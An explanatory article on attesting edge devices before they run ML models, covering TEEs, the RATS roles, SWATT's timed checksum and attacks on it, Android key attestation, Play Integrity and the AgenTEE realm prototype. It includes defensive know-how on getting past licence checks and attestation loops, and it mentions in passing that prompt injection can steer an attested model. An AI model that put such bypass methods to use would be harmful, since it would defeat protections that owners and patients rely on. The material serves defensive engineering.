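# Attesting an edge device before each inference session

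## How a device is checked before it runs a model

Device attestation is a procedure in which a machine produces signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running, and another party judges that evidence before trusting the machine with anything valuable. A network operator can use it to keep compromised laptops off a network. Edge devices, such as phones, cameras, gateways and microcontrollers, process data near where it arises instead of sending it to a data centre. Attestation can also be used to decide whether an edge device may perform inference, which means running a trained machine learning model on new data.

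Most systems that apply attestation to AI models are research prototypes or proposals. Suppose a hospital's radiology department keeps a gateway, a small computer that collects images from the scanners and runs a diagnostic model on each image. A software company trained the model and licensed it to the hospital for one year, for use only on that machine.

The company wants the check because its model sits on somebody else's hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, points out that an attacker who gets hold of a device, or gains administrator rights over its software, can take the whole model off its disk. The hospital wants to know that the gateway is free of malware before it sends patient images through it. Patients want their images kept private and read by the approved version of the model, but they depend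 on the hospital to ensure both. A regulator may want proof too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the moment of use, distinguishes monitoring, which tells a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true. It judges that companies could adopt attested inference within two or three years, but it bases this on hardware in cloud data centres, not on devices kept in hospitals.

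The possible attackers include a criminal who breaks in over the network, a thief who carries the gateway away, and the hospital itself or one of its technicians. The hospital is entitled to use the model, but it also has every opportunity to copy it, run it on a second machine or keep using it after the licence ends. Whoever holds the device can restart it, unplug the network cable or restore an earlier copy of its disk, and can take as long as they like.

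This section uses "attestation" in its technical sense. In AI governance, the word can also refer to documents that record a model's approved use and support its annual review. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* covers both meanings on one page.

### The protected part of the device

An operating system's report on itself is not useful evidence, because anyone with administrator rights can falsify it. The evidence has to come from somewhere the operating system cannot tamper with, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose code and data the ordinary operating system can neither read nor change. Phones already use TEEs for biometric login and to protect cryptographic keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes.

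Many edge devices get their TEE from Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. The normal world typically runs Linux and ordinary applications. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted applications, in memory that normal-world code cannot address. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a development board for embedded AI. An image classifier took only 5.61% longer in the secure world than in the normal world with the same runtime software. But the runtime itself nearly doubled the time compared with native code on Linux. The prototype was also limited to one thread and could not use the graphics processor, restrictions that would slow a large diagnostic model.

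The secure world is only as trustworthy as the code that started it. Secure boot therefore makes each stage of start-up authenticate the next before letting it run, beginning with read-only memory on the chip and keys in fuses that nobody can rewrite. The device also measures code and data before using them. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes. It records which code is present but doesn't stop that code from running. An old kernel with a known security hole may still carry a valid signature and pass secure boot, but anyone who compares its measurement with the current version's will see that they differ.

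Measurement also proceeds in a chain. The read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel may measure an application. The bootloader must not be able to alter the record of its own measurement, so the earlier stage signs that record or stores it where the bootloader cannot change it.

The device must then report its measurements in a form that an outsider can trust. It signs this evidence with an attestation key, a private key stored in protected hardware. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. An owner who extracts the private key can sign false evidence about the device, so the hardware must protect the key from the owner as well as from strangers.

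How well the hardware resists attack is a matter of degree. RAND's page repeats a claim by Vaultody, a vendor, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Engineers who build on such hardware are more careful. Vandenberghe and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the normal world, but they exclude fault injection, side channels (leaks through timing or power consumption) and invasive physical attacks. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Here it includes the chip, the boot code and the whole secure-world operating system.

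### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the usual vocabulary for the rest of the process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, released it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It defines roles and leaves the protocols open. One of its use cases is close to the hospital gateway, in which a manufacturer ships a machine learning model inside its devices and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, including "potentially the customer themselves".

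In RATS terms, the gateway is the attester because it produces evidence, meaning measurements and other signed claims about its own state. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the measurements that an approved state should produce, and applies a policy. The relying party, here the company's key server, releases or withholds the key to the model based on the verifier's result. An endorser, usually the chip or device manufacturer, vouches that devices of this type can measure and sign reliably, and a reference value provider supplies the reference values.

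The last role involves more than clerical work. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module security chip, points out that a software hash becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to something real, such as an audit of the code. Someone also has to keep the list current with every update. The common IETF format for exchanging reference values and endorsements was still a draft in 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

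The roles can share a machine. With a local verifier, a protected component on the gateway compares the measurements with reference values that it already holds. With a remote verifier, the gateway sends its evidence over the network and the company's server checks it. The server may return a signed result that the gateway stores and presents elsewhere, like a passport. Alternatively, the key server may forward the evidence to a verifier, as an employer does in a background check.

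With a remote verifier, the device holder controls neither the policy nor the decision, and the decision can be reversed later. Vandenberghe and colleagues rejected remote attestation because it needs a connection and some devices have to start without internet access. Their prototype uses a simpler method. The distributor burns a root key into fuses that only the secure world can read, and a trusted application derives the model key from it, checks the model's signature and decrypts the file. This works offline, but it relies on secure boot to keep bad code away from the key and produces no evidence that an outside party could check. Once the key and the encrypted model are on the device, the distributor can no longer refuse to let it run the model.

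A local verifier that does judge evidence has a related problem, because its reference values, policy and source of time are all on the machine the attacker holds. An attacker who can edit the reference values doesn't need to forge the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues also observe that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot rely on a clock outside the TEE.

### The check from request to expiry

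With a remote verifier, the check starts when the gateway asks to begin a session, the period of inference that one successful check permits. The server answers with a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. Without a nonce, the gateway could send evidence recorded when it was healthy. Apple's App Attest service, which an app uses to show its server that it is genuine, works the same way. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* tells developers to issue a unique challenge each time and keep it for later comparison.

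The gateway then collects its measurements. The bootloader and kernel were measured at the last start-up, but the TEE can hash the encrypted model and the policy file during the check. The TEE adds the nonce to these measurements and signs them all with the attestation key.

A correct nonce shows that the device signed the bundle after the server asked for it. The measurements inside may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues therefore add the age of the measurement to the time since the server sent the nonce:

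(time of verdict − time of sending nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

If a gateway answers within two seconds but last started forty days ago, its measurements are forty days and two seconds old. A company that requires measurements less than a day old must refuse the session or make the gateway restart. The device reports the age of its own measurements, so the calculation is correct only if the device reports that age accurately.

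*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes three checks the verifier makes when the bundle arrives. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the nonce must be fresh. Passing all three checks is evidence that a genuine TEE launched with the approved software.

A valid signature shows only that the evidence is authentic. A genuine gateway with badly outdated firmware can still sign valid evidence of that firmware. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which describes a design for servers rather than edge devices, therefore treats the authenticity of the evidence and the state of the platform as independent conditions. It adds two more, the identity of the application and the context of the current connection, so that good evidence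 from one connection does not count for another.

An uncompromised device may still not be authorised to run the model. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. At this point, the verifier checks the gateway's governance state: which model version and policy version are in force, whether the licence covers this device and has not expired, and whether the company has revoked permission. RFC 9334 has no special category for licences, but its ordinary comparisons are enough. The model's hash must equal an approved value, the policy version must fall in an allowed range, and the device's identity must belong to the set of licensed devices.

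If all of this succeeds, the server releases the model's decryption key, which it should encrypt so that only the attested TEE can read it. In *Amulet* (2025), a research design for protecting models on users' devices, the TEE first completes remote attestation with the provider's server. The device then downloads the encrypted weights, and the TEE decrypts them with a key that it derives from the attestation exchange. The graphics processor, which is outside the TEE, receives only scrambled weights, and the TEE unscrambles its results.

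Each session needs an end. The relying party can set a maximum age for the verifier's result, or the result can carry an expiry time. Neither closes the time-of-check gap, the interval after a check in which the device can change, but a shorter session narrows it. A session can last anywhere from a single query to hours of use. On the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google advises app developers to pick the moments worth protecting, such as launching the app, transferring money and generating AI content. Frequent checks can interrupt work. If the company's server is unreachable when a session ends, the radiologists lose their tool, so a hospital may reasonably want longer sessions than a security engineer would choose.

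### Why the check has to release a secret

If the gateway stores the model unencrypted and the server returns only a pass or fail result, a technician with administrator rights can bypass the check, even if the cryptography behind it is flawless. An ordinary program on the gateway enforces the result by not starting the model after a fail. The technician can edit that program to start the model anyway, or load the model into a different program that doesn't use the check.

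Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a 2024 research tool that automates this kind of attack. It locates the model inside a mobile app, identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it, and writes scripts that call that code directly. The scripts can bypass restrictions such as licence verification. In a test on 1,511 popular apps, DeMistify reused the models of 1,250, or 82.73%. This shows that someone who controls the software around a model often faces few obstacles to reusing it. The figure does not measure how often licence checks fail, because some of those apps may not have had one.

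The Trusted Computing Group's general rule is that a verifier must have privileges to grant or withhold, because one that only logs results where nobody looks has no effect on security. For a model on an edge device, the decryption key is the natural thing to withhold. A technician who deletes the check then gains nothing, because the file on the disk is unreadable without the key, and the check was the only way to get it. In the TDX server design, too, inference cannot run until the necessary key arrives, and each party decides whether to release its own asset.

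Encryption alone does not protect a model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude from the DeMistify results that existing protections, including encryption, were not enough. An app that decrypts its model in the normal world, outside the TEE, exposes the weights to an attacker. The relying party has to send the key into the TEE, and the decrypted weights have to stay there or be obfuscated before they leave. If the TEE kept the key permanently, only the first session would require a check.

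A plain verdict works well in only one case, when the server that reads it also runs the model. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that in Android's Play Integrity service, an app's backend server reads the signals about a phone, and the server's owner decides how the app should respond. The user cannot edit that server, so it can enforce the verdict by refusing to answer. Refusing no longer works once a readable copy of the model is on the phone, because the phone doesn't need anything from the server.

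### Microsoft's renewable lease

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, guidance from September 2026, applies the same reasoning to equipment that customers own and operate. It says that before anyone releases model weights, keys or data, a verifier must determine whether it can trust the runtime, which is the platform that will execute the model. The verifier must also determine whether it can trust the components that will go into that runtime, such as the weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and the indexes from which the model retrieves documents.

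Microsoft wants attestation of the runtime as well as provenance for the components, meaning a verifiable record of where each one came from and how it was built. It wants both because an approved runtime can load a poisoned model, and a sound model can run on a compromised platform. On the gateway, measuring the model file would show that it is the file on the company's list, but not that the company's build system was clean when it produced the file. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another runtime that must supply evidence, and follows the chain back until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts.

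The guidance also treats release as a renewable lease. A device's state can change after deployment, so permission lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. This suits the gateway better than a single check at installation, but it is in tension with Microsoft's requirement that a disconnected device verify and enforce locally, since such a device cannot receive live policy updates or revocations. If the hardware cannot protect the assets or give acceptable evidence, the device should postpone the risky operation or revalidate first. The guidance leaves the customer to decide how long a lease should last and what a hospital does when one expires during an outage. It names hospitals, factories and vehicles as settings but reports no deployment in any of them.

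A valid lease also doesn't ensure that the model acts as intended. Microsoft assumes that attackers will succeed at prompt injection, in which hostile text in the input steers the model, and an attested runtime will still run a steered model. Microsoft's remedy is a mediator outside the model, a component that uses fixed rules to decide which of the model's proposed actions may go ahead. Attestation can show that the mediator is in place and unaltered, but not that every action its rules permit is safe.

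### Where the loop can be attacked

A person who wants the gateway to run the model without permission has several places to try:

- the boot code that takes the first measurement
- the attestation key, which a thief could use to sign false evidence
- the exchange of nonce and evidence, which an attacker can relay to a genuine device; Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* warns developers about a single compromised device that serves others
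- the reference values and policies, on the verifier or on the way to it
- the licence and revocation records, which the holder can replace with older copies
- the clock or counter that decides when a session ends
- the interval between the check and the use
- the decrypted model, in memory or on its way to the graphics processor

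## Evidence from software and from hardware in SWATT and Android

The check on the hospital gateway depends on an attestation key that protected hardware keeps out of the owner's reach. Many small devices have no such hardware because, as Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann note in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (2011), it costs too much for them. Software-based attestation tries to get evidence from these devices by using a time limit instead of a secret key. The verifier gives the device a calculation to run over the contents of its own memory, which should take longer if the device is running code that hides changes to that memory.

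SWATT, the best-known scheme of this kind, is a research design for microcontrollers that Seshadri, Perrig, van Doorn and Khosla published in 2004. Android key attestation, which phones already use, relies on keys in hardware. Neither was designed for AI models, so it is unclear how much of the gateway's check each could supply.

### SWATT's timed walk through memory

A SWATT verifier has a copy of what should be in the device's memory. It sends the device a random challenge, which serves the same purpose as a nonce. The device uses the challenge to seed a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers that anyone with the seed can reproduce. The device combines this sequence with part of a running checksum to choose each memory address, then mixes the value it reads there into the checksum. At the end, it returns the checksum.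 The verifier computes the expected checksum the same way from its own copy, and it knows how long the process should take because it has timed an honest device beforehand.

Malware could keep a copy of the original bytes in spare memory and read from it whenever the walk reaches a byte that the malware has altered, so the checksum would still come out right. But nobody can predict when the walk will reach such a byte, because the challenge is new and each address depends on the checksum so far. The malware therefore has to test every address before reading it, which takes time. If the device read its memory in order, the malware's author would know exactly when to switch to the copy, and the deception would add almost no time.

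A random walk needs many more reads than a straight pass, because it returns to some addresses before it has reached others. Suppose memory has m words and each read picks one at random. One read misses a particular word with probability 1 − 1/m, so the probability that k reads all miss it is

(1 − 1/m)^k ≈ e^(−k/m)

After m random reads of a memory with m words, about 37% of the words are still unread. After m ln m reads, each word has a 1/m chance of being unread, so on average one word is still unread.

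For a microcontroller with 16 KB of program memory, m is 16,384 bytes and ln m is about 9.7, so the walk needs about 159,000 reads. That many reads have about one chance in 16,000 of missing a single altered byte.

SWATT tests its scheme on an 8-bit Atmel microcontroller. An honest device took 23 clock cycles per pass through the checksum loop. A cheating device also had to test each address, and the fastest test the paper found added three cycles, making the device 13% slower. On a chip running at 4 MHz, 159,000 reads would take an honest device 0.91 seconds and a cheating one 1.03 seconds, so the verifier has to tell them apart by a difference of 0.12 seconds.

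### What the time limit assumes

The verifier can set a fair time limit only if it knows the device's exact processor, clock speed and memory. An attacker who fits a faster chip can do the extra tests and still answer on time. SWATT assumes the attacker does not change the hardware, which is a strong assumption when the attacker may have physical access to the device.

Network delay must also vary by less than the time difference the verifier has to detect. The verifier can increase that difference by requesting more memory reads. Ten times as many would increase it to about 1.2 seconds, but the device would then spend at least nine seconds on the checksum instead of its normal work.

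The device must have no outside help during the check. It holds no secret, so a correct answer doesn't show which machine calculated it. A laptop with a clean copy of the memory could calculate the checksum faster than the microcontroller and pass it along. Sadeghi and colleagues describe software attestation as generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks for reasons like this. The verifier needs a connection to the device with no other machines in between, which the internet doesn't provide.

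The last assumption is that the checksum code is as fast as possible. If an attacker can do the checksum calculation in 20 cycles instead of 23, the three cycles for the address test fit inside the time limit. It is difficult to prove that no faster version exists, even if designers search hard and fail to find one.

### The objections of 2009 and the reply

*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented two general classes of attack on schemes that rely on tight timing or on a lack of free space for malicious code. In a return-oriented attack, the malware assembles its behaviour from fragments of the legitimate program, so a checksum of program memory may find no foreign code. In a compression attack, the malware compresses the legitimate program to make room for itself and recovers the original bytes when the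 verifier's calculation needs them.

The paper also describes specific attacks on SWATT and on schemes based on a related technique, ICE (Indisputable Code Execution). Castelluccia and colleagues implemented all the attacks on commodity sensors and argued that the schemes would be hard to fix.

Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, contested the findings in a refutation published in 2010. Partial defences also exist against both classes of attack. A verifier can extend the walk to data memory, where a return-oriented attack may keep its instructions, although it must first put that memory into a known state. Compression slows the device during a random walk, because it has to decompress whatever the next address requires. Compression is better suited to attacking schemes that fill free space and rely less on timing.

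The 2009 attacks give good reason to distrust a checksum that covers only program memory but, given this dispute, they do not prove that every timed checksum fails. An outside helper is a problem whichever side was right, because SWATT's assumptions rule out a helper, which a networked device can easily have.

### Timing a gateway that runs a neural network

The microcontroller in SWATT's experiment did one thing at a time at a predictable speed. The gateway has several processor cores, caches, a graphics processor and a network connection. Its read times depend on what the caches hold and what the other cores are doing. Its clock may also slow down when the chip is hot, for example after a long run of scans. Response times from an uncompromised gateway could easily vary by more than 13%.

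Cheating would also cause a smaller relative slowdown on a gateway. A random read from its main memory may take around 100 nanoseconds, most of it spent waiting. At 2 GHz, one extra comparison takes about half a nanosecond, or 0.5% of that time. On processors with virtual memory, the hardware already translates every address, so an attacker who controls the translation can redirect reads without adding a comparison.

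In SWATT, each address depends on the previous checksum, so the cores cannot split the memory walk between them. The attacker can still use the spare cores and the graphics processor for other work, so the gateway itself may contain hardware that helps the attacker.

The walk also takes a long time on a device with a large memory. If the gateway has 4 GB and the walk reads eight bytes at a time, m is about 537 million and m ln m is about 10.8 billion. At 100 nanoseconds each, those reads would take about 18 minutes. The gateway would have to stop running the model throughout, because the verifier must know what each word of memory should contain, and a neural network writes new intermediate results into memory with every image.

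Researchers have made progress on reducing the interruption, at least for smaller devices. *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, adapts software-based attestation to embedded devices with strict deadlines by running it on a dedicated processor core. In a dissertation, Surminski calls it the first software-based scheme for such devices and explains that added security mechanisms often disturb a device's timing. Even with a dedicated core, reading gigabytes of memory is still slow.

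SWATT has the advantage of reading memory at the time of the check, so a walk that included the model's weights would test the copy in memory. But the company can't safely use a good result, because the gateway has no protected key with which to receive the model's decryption key, and malware that arrives after the walk could read anything the company sends.

### Android's signed description of a phone

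Android bases attestation on a key held in hardware. Apps create and use cryptographic keys through a service called Keystore. On suitable phones, a protected component named KeyMint holds the private keys inside the TEE or in StrongBox, a separate security module built to resist physical tampering. According to Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, apps and remote servers had no reliable way to tell whether a key was in hardware until Android 7.0 added key attestation.

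The feature also has uses outside AI. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes how a credential issuer can use it to confirm that the holder's key is stored in a TEE or StrongBox and that nobody can export or clone it.

Suppose the radiology company also offers its model in an Android tablet app. The exchange, as A-SIT Plus, an Austrian developer of attestation software, sets it out, would go as follows:

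1. The company's server sends the app a fresh challenge.
2. The app asks KeyMint for a new key pair and passes on the challenge.
3. KeyMint produces a certificate for the new public key. The certificate has an extension containing the challenge, the properties of the key and a description of the device.
4. The app sends this certificate to the server, along with the chain of further certificates that connects it to a root.

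The server checks that each certificate in the chain has a valid signature from the one above it, that the root is one it trusts, and that Google has not revoked any of the keys. It then compares the challenge and the device description with what it requires. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers against running these checks on the phone, where a compromised Android system could interfere with the result.

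An attacker can use an attested key to sign further certificates and put an extension with a false device description in one of them. The server must therefore trust only the extension closest to the root of the chain, which comes from the secure hardware.

### Who stands behind the chain

A valid certificate chain to Google's root means the key is in hardware Google believes to be secure, and the key has the properties listed in the certificate. With any other root, Google makes no claim about the hardware. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 may produce similar-looking certificates in software, but the signing key is in Android's public source code, so anyone could have made them.

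The maker of an Android device without Google Play may set up its own root and decide what its attestation data means. Google says it knows of no maker that has done so. A company that builds medical gateways on Android would have to run its own root or choose hardware that carries Google's certificates.

Google also began signing attestation chains with a new root in February 2026, and devices that receive their attestation certificates over the network were to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older devices with keys installed at the factory stay on the old root. A server needs to trust both roots, or it will reject healthy phones.

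Google's Remote Key Provisioning replaces factory keys with shorter-lived certificates delivered over the network, and it lets Google revoke a single device. Google's guidance says that this method was optional in Android 15 and is the only one supported on devices launching with Android 16, whereas the Android Open Source Project says Android 15 already requires it. Both sources describe a move away from factory keys, because these keys can leak and every server must then start rejecting them.

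### Boot state, lock and patch level

The most useful part of the device description for a pre-session check is the group of fields on start-up. One field states whether the bootloader is locked. A locked bootloader means that the phone started a signed system image that passed Verified Boot, Android's form of secure boot. Another gives the result as one of four states:

- Verified: the chain of trust runs back to the manufacturer's key.
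- Self-signed: the image passed, but under a key that the user installed.
- Unverified: the bootloader is unlocked, so anyone with the device can change the system freely.
- Failed: the image did not pass, and the other start-up fields carry no guarantee.

The description also contains a hash of the key that verified the system and a digest of all the data that Verified Boot protects. These allow a more precise policy than a list of acceptable colours or labels. If the hospital builds and signs its own version of Android, its tablets will report the self-signed state. The company could still accept them by adding the hospital's key to its reference values.

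The operating system's patch level is a year and month, such as 202608 for August 2026, while the kernel and the vendor's software have their own patch levels, which also include the day. The Android Open Source Project recommends using the operating system's level to judge whether a phone is up to date. A server could refuse any tablet whose operating system patch level is older than a chosen month, even if its boot state is Verified.

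Android offers optional ID attestation, which can support a licence tied to one machine. Before a phone leaves the factory, its maker stores protected values derived from identifiers such as the serial number. An app supplies the identifier it wants confirmed, and the TEE includes it in the certificate only if it matches the stored values. Someone who unlocks the bootloader can make Android display another serial number but can't alter the values the TEE uses for this check.

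All of this describes the phone as it was when KeyMint generated the key, so the company has to ask for a new key with a new challenge before each session.

### What Play Integrity adds

Google recommends that app developers get the benefits of key attestation through its Play Integrity service. A developer that uses key attestation alone verifies the certificates on its own server. With Play Integrity, Google does most of the verification and gives the developer a verdict on the phone, along with information that the certificate chain does not contain.

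That information includes whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed and whether the user's account has a Play licence for it. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises developers to check these details, along with the nonce or request hash, before the device verdict. Developers can also opt in to signals such as known malware on the phone, other apps that may be capturing the screen, or an unusual number of requests from one device. The Play licence gives the user permission to have the app, but it doesn't license a particular model or a set number of inferences.

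The device verdict has three main labels. The Android Developers Blog announced stricter rules for them in December 2024, and they took effect in May 2025. On Android 13 and later, Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines them like this:

- **Basic integrity** requires an attestation root that Google provided. The bootloader may be unlocked and the system unverified.
- **Device integrity** requires hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and that the phone loaded a certified manufacturer's image.
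- **Strong integrity** adds a security update within the last year for every partition of the device, including the operating system and the vendor's software.

The basic label would be of little use to a company that wants to protect a model, because Google says it cannot guarantee that a phone with only this label isn't acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android. Requiring the strong label would exclude some users. Google estimated that the one-year rule would reduce strong responses by about 14.5%. The strong label also guarantees less on Android 12 and earlier, where it requires hardware-backed proof of boot integrity but no recent update, so a server that accepts older phones should also check the Android version.

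As an exception to the hardware requirement, Google can use other signals to issue a temporary device verdict when hardware-backed signals are unavailable. This keeps users from losing access when their phone's attestation fails, but a company that insists on hardware evidence has reason to check the certificate chain directly.

Using the verdict also means trusting Google's service and the way its result reaches the server. According to guidelines from the BMI, Germany's interior ministry, the key for verifying a Play Integrity token comes from Google's developer console. The developer must retrieve it securely because no certificate chain authenticates it.

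The service has two kinds of request. A classic request triggers a new evaluation and typically takes seconds. A standard request uses data cached on the phone and takes a few hundred milliseconds. Each app has a default limit of 10,000 requests a day, although developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more. The default would let a company check each of 500 tablets twenty times a day, which is enough for a check at the start of each work session but not before every image in a busy department.

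Play Integrity also needs the Google Play Store and Google Play services on the device. It covers Android tablets, televisions and cars, among others, but it cannot attest the hospital's gateway if the gateway runs ordinary Linux.

### A healthy phone with an unknown model

If the company receives a valid chain to Google's root, a fresh challenge, a Verified boot state and a recent patch level, it has good evidence that a genuine device started approved system software and holds the new private key in protected hardware. This conclusion assumes that the hardware is sound and the attestation key has stayed secret.

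The evidence doesn't cover everything that happens after start-up. If an attacker takes over Android through a security hole while it is running, the record still shows a clean boot. A recent patch level makes this less likely, but a phone can get even the strong Play Integrity label while almost a year behind on patches.

Android's attestation certificate does not identify the model. Its digest covers the software that Verified Boot protects, whereas an app usually downloads a model later and stores it with its other data. The certificate can name the app that may use the key and give its version, but Android supplies this information, so it is only as reliable as the running system. A model packed inside the app has a little more protection, since Play Integrity can show that the app matches a version from Google Play. If the app can download several models, the verdict is the same for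 all of them. Evidence about the model requires a different design, such as ML-EAT or KNOX.

The attestation also does not verify what the app computes. The app could run the approved model on the wrong images, or alter the diagnosis before showing it to the radiologist, without changing the attested fields.

Protecting the private key doesn't protect the weights. The company could encrypt the model's decryption key so that only the attested private key can recover it, but an ordinary app would still decrypt the model in the normal world, because key attestation doesn't provide a trusted program inside the TEE to handle the weights.

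| | SWATT | Android key attestation and Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Known, unmodified hardware; steady network delay; no outside helper; the fastest possible checksum code | Sound protected hardware and boot code; secret attestation keys; trustworthy certification. Play Integrity also needs Google's software and servers |
| Cost | No special hardware, but about m ln m memory reads, during which the device normally stops other work | Protected hardware in each device, plus certificates and revocation lists to maintain. Play Integrity adds a request to Google and a default daily limit |
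| Adversary | Controls the device's software before the check, but cannot change its hardware or get help during the check | Controls the network or installs a modified system before start-up, but cannot extract an attestation key. Takeover after a clean boot may go unnoticed |

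## How AgenTEE releases a model only to an attested virtual machine

Android's key attestation doesn't give the radiology company a safe place to send its model, because the app that decrypts the model runs in the normal world. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a research prototype that provides a protected place inside the device. The prototype is designed for agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and call other services to carry it out. One company may supply the model, another the agent's code and a third a banking or travel application. These companies don't trust one another or the operating system on the user's device.

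AgenTEE therefore puts each part in its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. Each part's owner sends the part only after attesting the virtual machine that will receive it.

### Realms and the firmware that guards them

The virtual machines depend on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension of the Armv9-A processor design. TrustZone has one secure world, which device makers usually reserve for a few small services of their own. CCA adds a realm world, where outside companies can run ordinary software in protected virtual machines called realms. It also adds a root world for the monitor, the firmware that switches the processor between worlds.

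A protected table records which world owns each 4 KB block of physical memory, and the hardware checks it on every access. Code in a realm can read normal-world memory, so it can exchange data with the rest of the device. Normal-world code that tries to read realm memory causes a fault. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that blocks can change worlds while the device is running, so the device can create a realm on demand and reclaim the memory later.

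On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor, which divides processor time and memory among virtual machines, can read everything inside them. CCA leaves the hypervisor in charge of these resources but makes it go through firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). Before the hypervisor can assign a block of memory to a realm, the RMM checks that the block belongs to the realm world and that no other realm is using it. A compromised hypervisor can still withhold resources from a realm or shut it down, but it cannot read the realm's contents.

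For this reason, the host operating system and hypervisor are outside the TCB. AgenTEE reports about 300,000 lines of code for the hypervisor and about 27,000 for the RMM. But the hardware table separates only the worlds. The RMM separates one realm from another in software, so a bug in the RMM could expose one company's model to another company's code.

The RMM also supplies the evidence, an attestation token that it returns when a realm requests one. The token is a signed set of claims about the realm and the platform. One claim, the realm initial measurement, covers the realm's configuration and the contents of its memory at launch.

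### From launch to the first query

AgenTEE uses separate realms for the agent runtime, the inference engine and the third-party applications. Each one starts the same way:

1. The device loads a publicly available software image into the realm, and the RMM measures it. The image contains no secrets.
2. The realm opens a connection to its owner's server using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.
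3. The realm sends its signed attestation token to the owner.
4. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values.
5. If they match, the owner sends its asset over the same connection. This could be the model's weights, the agent's code or the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model.

The owner acts as both verifier and relying party. The owner must also tie the token to that TLS connection, or an attacker could relay a token from a genuine realm.

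Because the model arrives after launch, the initial measurement identifies the program that receives the model but not the model itself. The company knows which model it sent, but a regulator who saw only the token would not.

The agent and the model must then exchange messages. Under standard CCA, a realm's memory is either private or open to the hypervisor, so two realms would have to encrypt everything they pass to each other. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2025) extends the RMM so that realms can share memory that the hypervisor cannot read. AgenTEE uses this design for its trusted channel.

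To set up the channel, each owner attests the other owner's realm as well as its own. Each realm's attestation token includes a unique identifier that the RMM gave the realm at creation, and each owner passes the other realm's verified identifier to its own realm. One realm creates the shared memory and specifies the other as its partner. The RMM connects them only after the partner specifies the creator in return, and the creator can revoke access later.

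The identifier prevents a malicious hypervisor from substituting another realm for one that has passed attestation. In standard CCA, the RMM identifies a realm by the memory address of its record, and the hypervisor chooses that address. The hypervisor could therefore shut down an attested realm and start another at the same address. With CAEC, the replacement gets a new identifier, so the RMM will not connect it. In CAEC's tests, sharing memory also took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through memory that the hypervisor can read.

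Once the channel is open, the agent realm signals to the normal world that it is ready, and an ordinary app then passes the user's requests to the agent. AgenTEE assumes that users trust their own device, including the operating system that handles their input. That assumption would be a problem for the hospital because malware in the gateway's Linux system could read patients' images on their way to the realm, even though it couldn't read the weights.

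### Timings from an emulated realm world

AgenTEE's results come from emulation, because its designers could not buy a device with CCA. They ran OpenCCA on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small $250 computer with an older Arm processor. *OpenCCA* (Bertschi and Shinde, 2025) modifies the board's firmware so that software written for CCA can run on it. The emulated realm world runs inside the normal world, and dummy registers replace the ones that would control the memory checks.

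Bertschi and Shinde say that OpenCCA is not meant to match CCA's security. The prototype can therefore show that AgenTEE's software works and roughly how fast it runs, but not that its realms would keep an attacker out. CAEC's designers also ran their memory sharing on Arm's official simulator, which does emulate CCA hardware but cannot measure speed, and saw no errors.

The AgenTEE tests used a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small language models. The GPT-2 Medium file was 437 MB and the Llama 3.2 file, with about a billion parameters, was 773 MB. For comparison, the team ran the agent and the model as two ordinary processes and as two ordinary virtual machines. These are the median times over nine queries, in seconds, from the agent's request to the model's complete answer:

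| Agent and model | Two processes | Two virtual machines | Two realms | Realms compared with processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | +5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | +4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | +4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | +4.9% |

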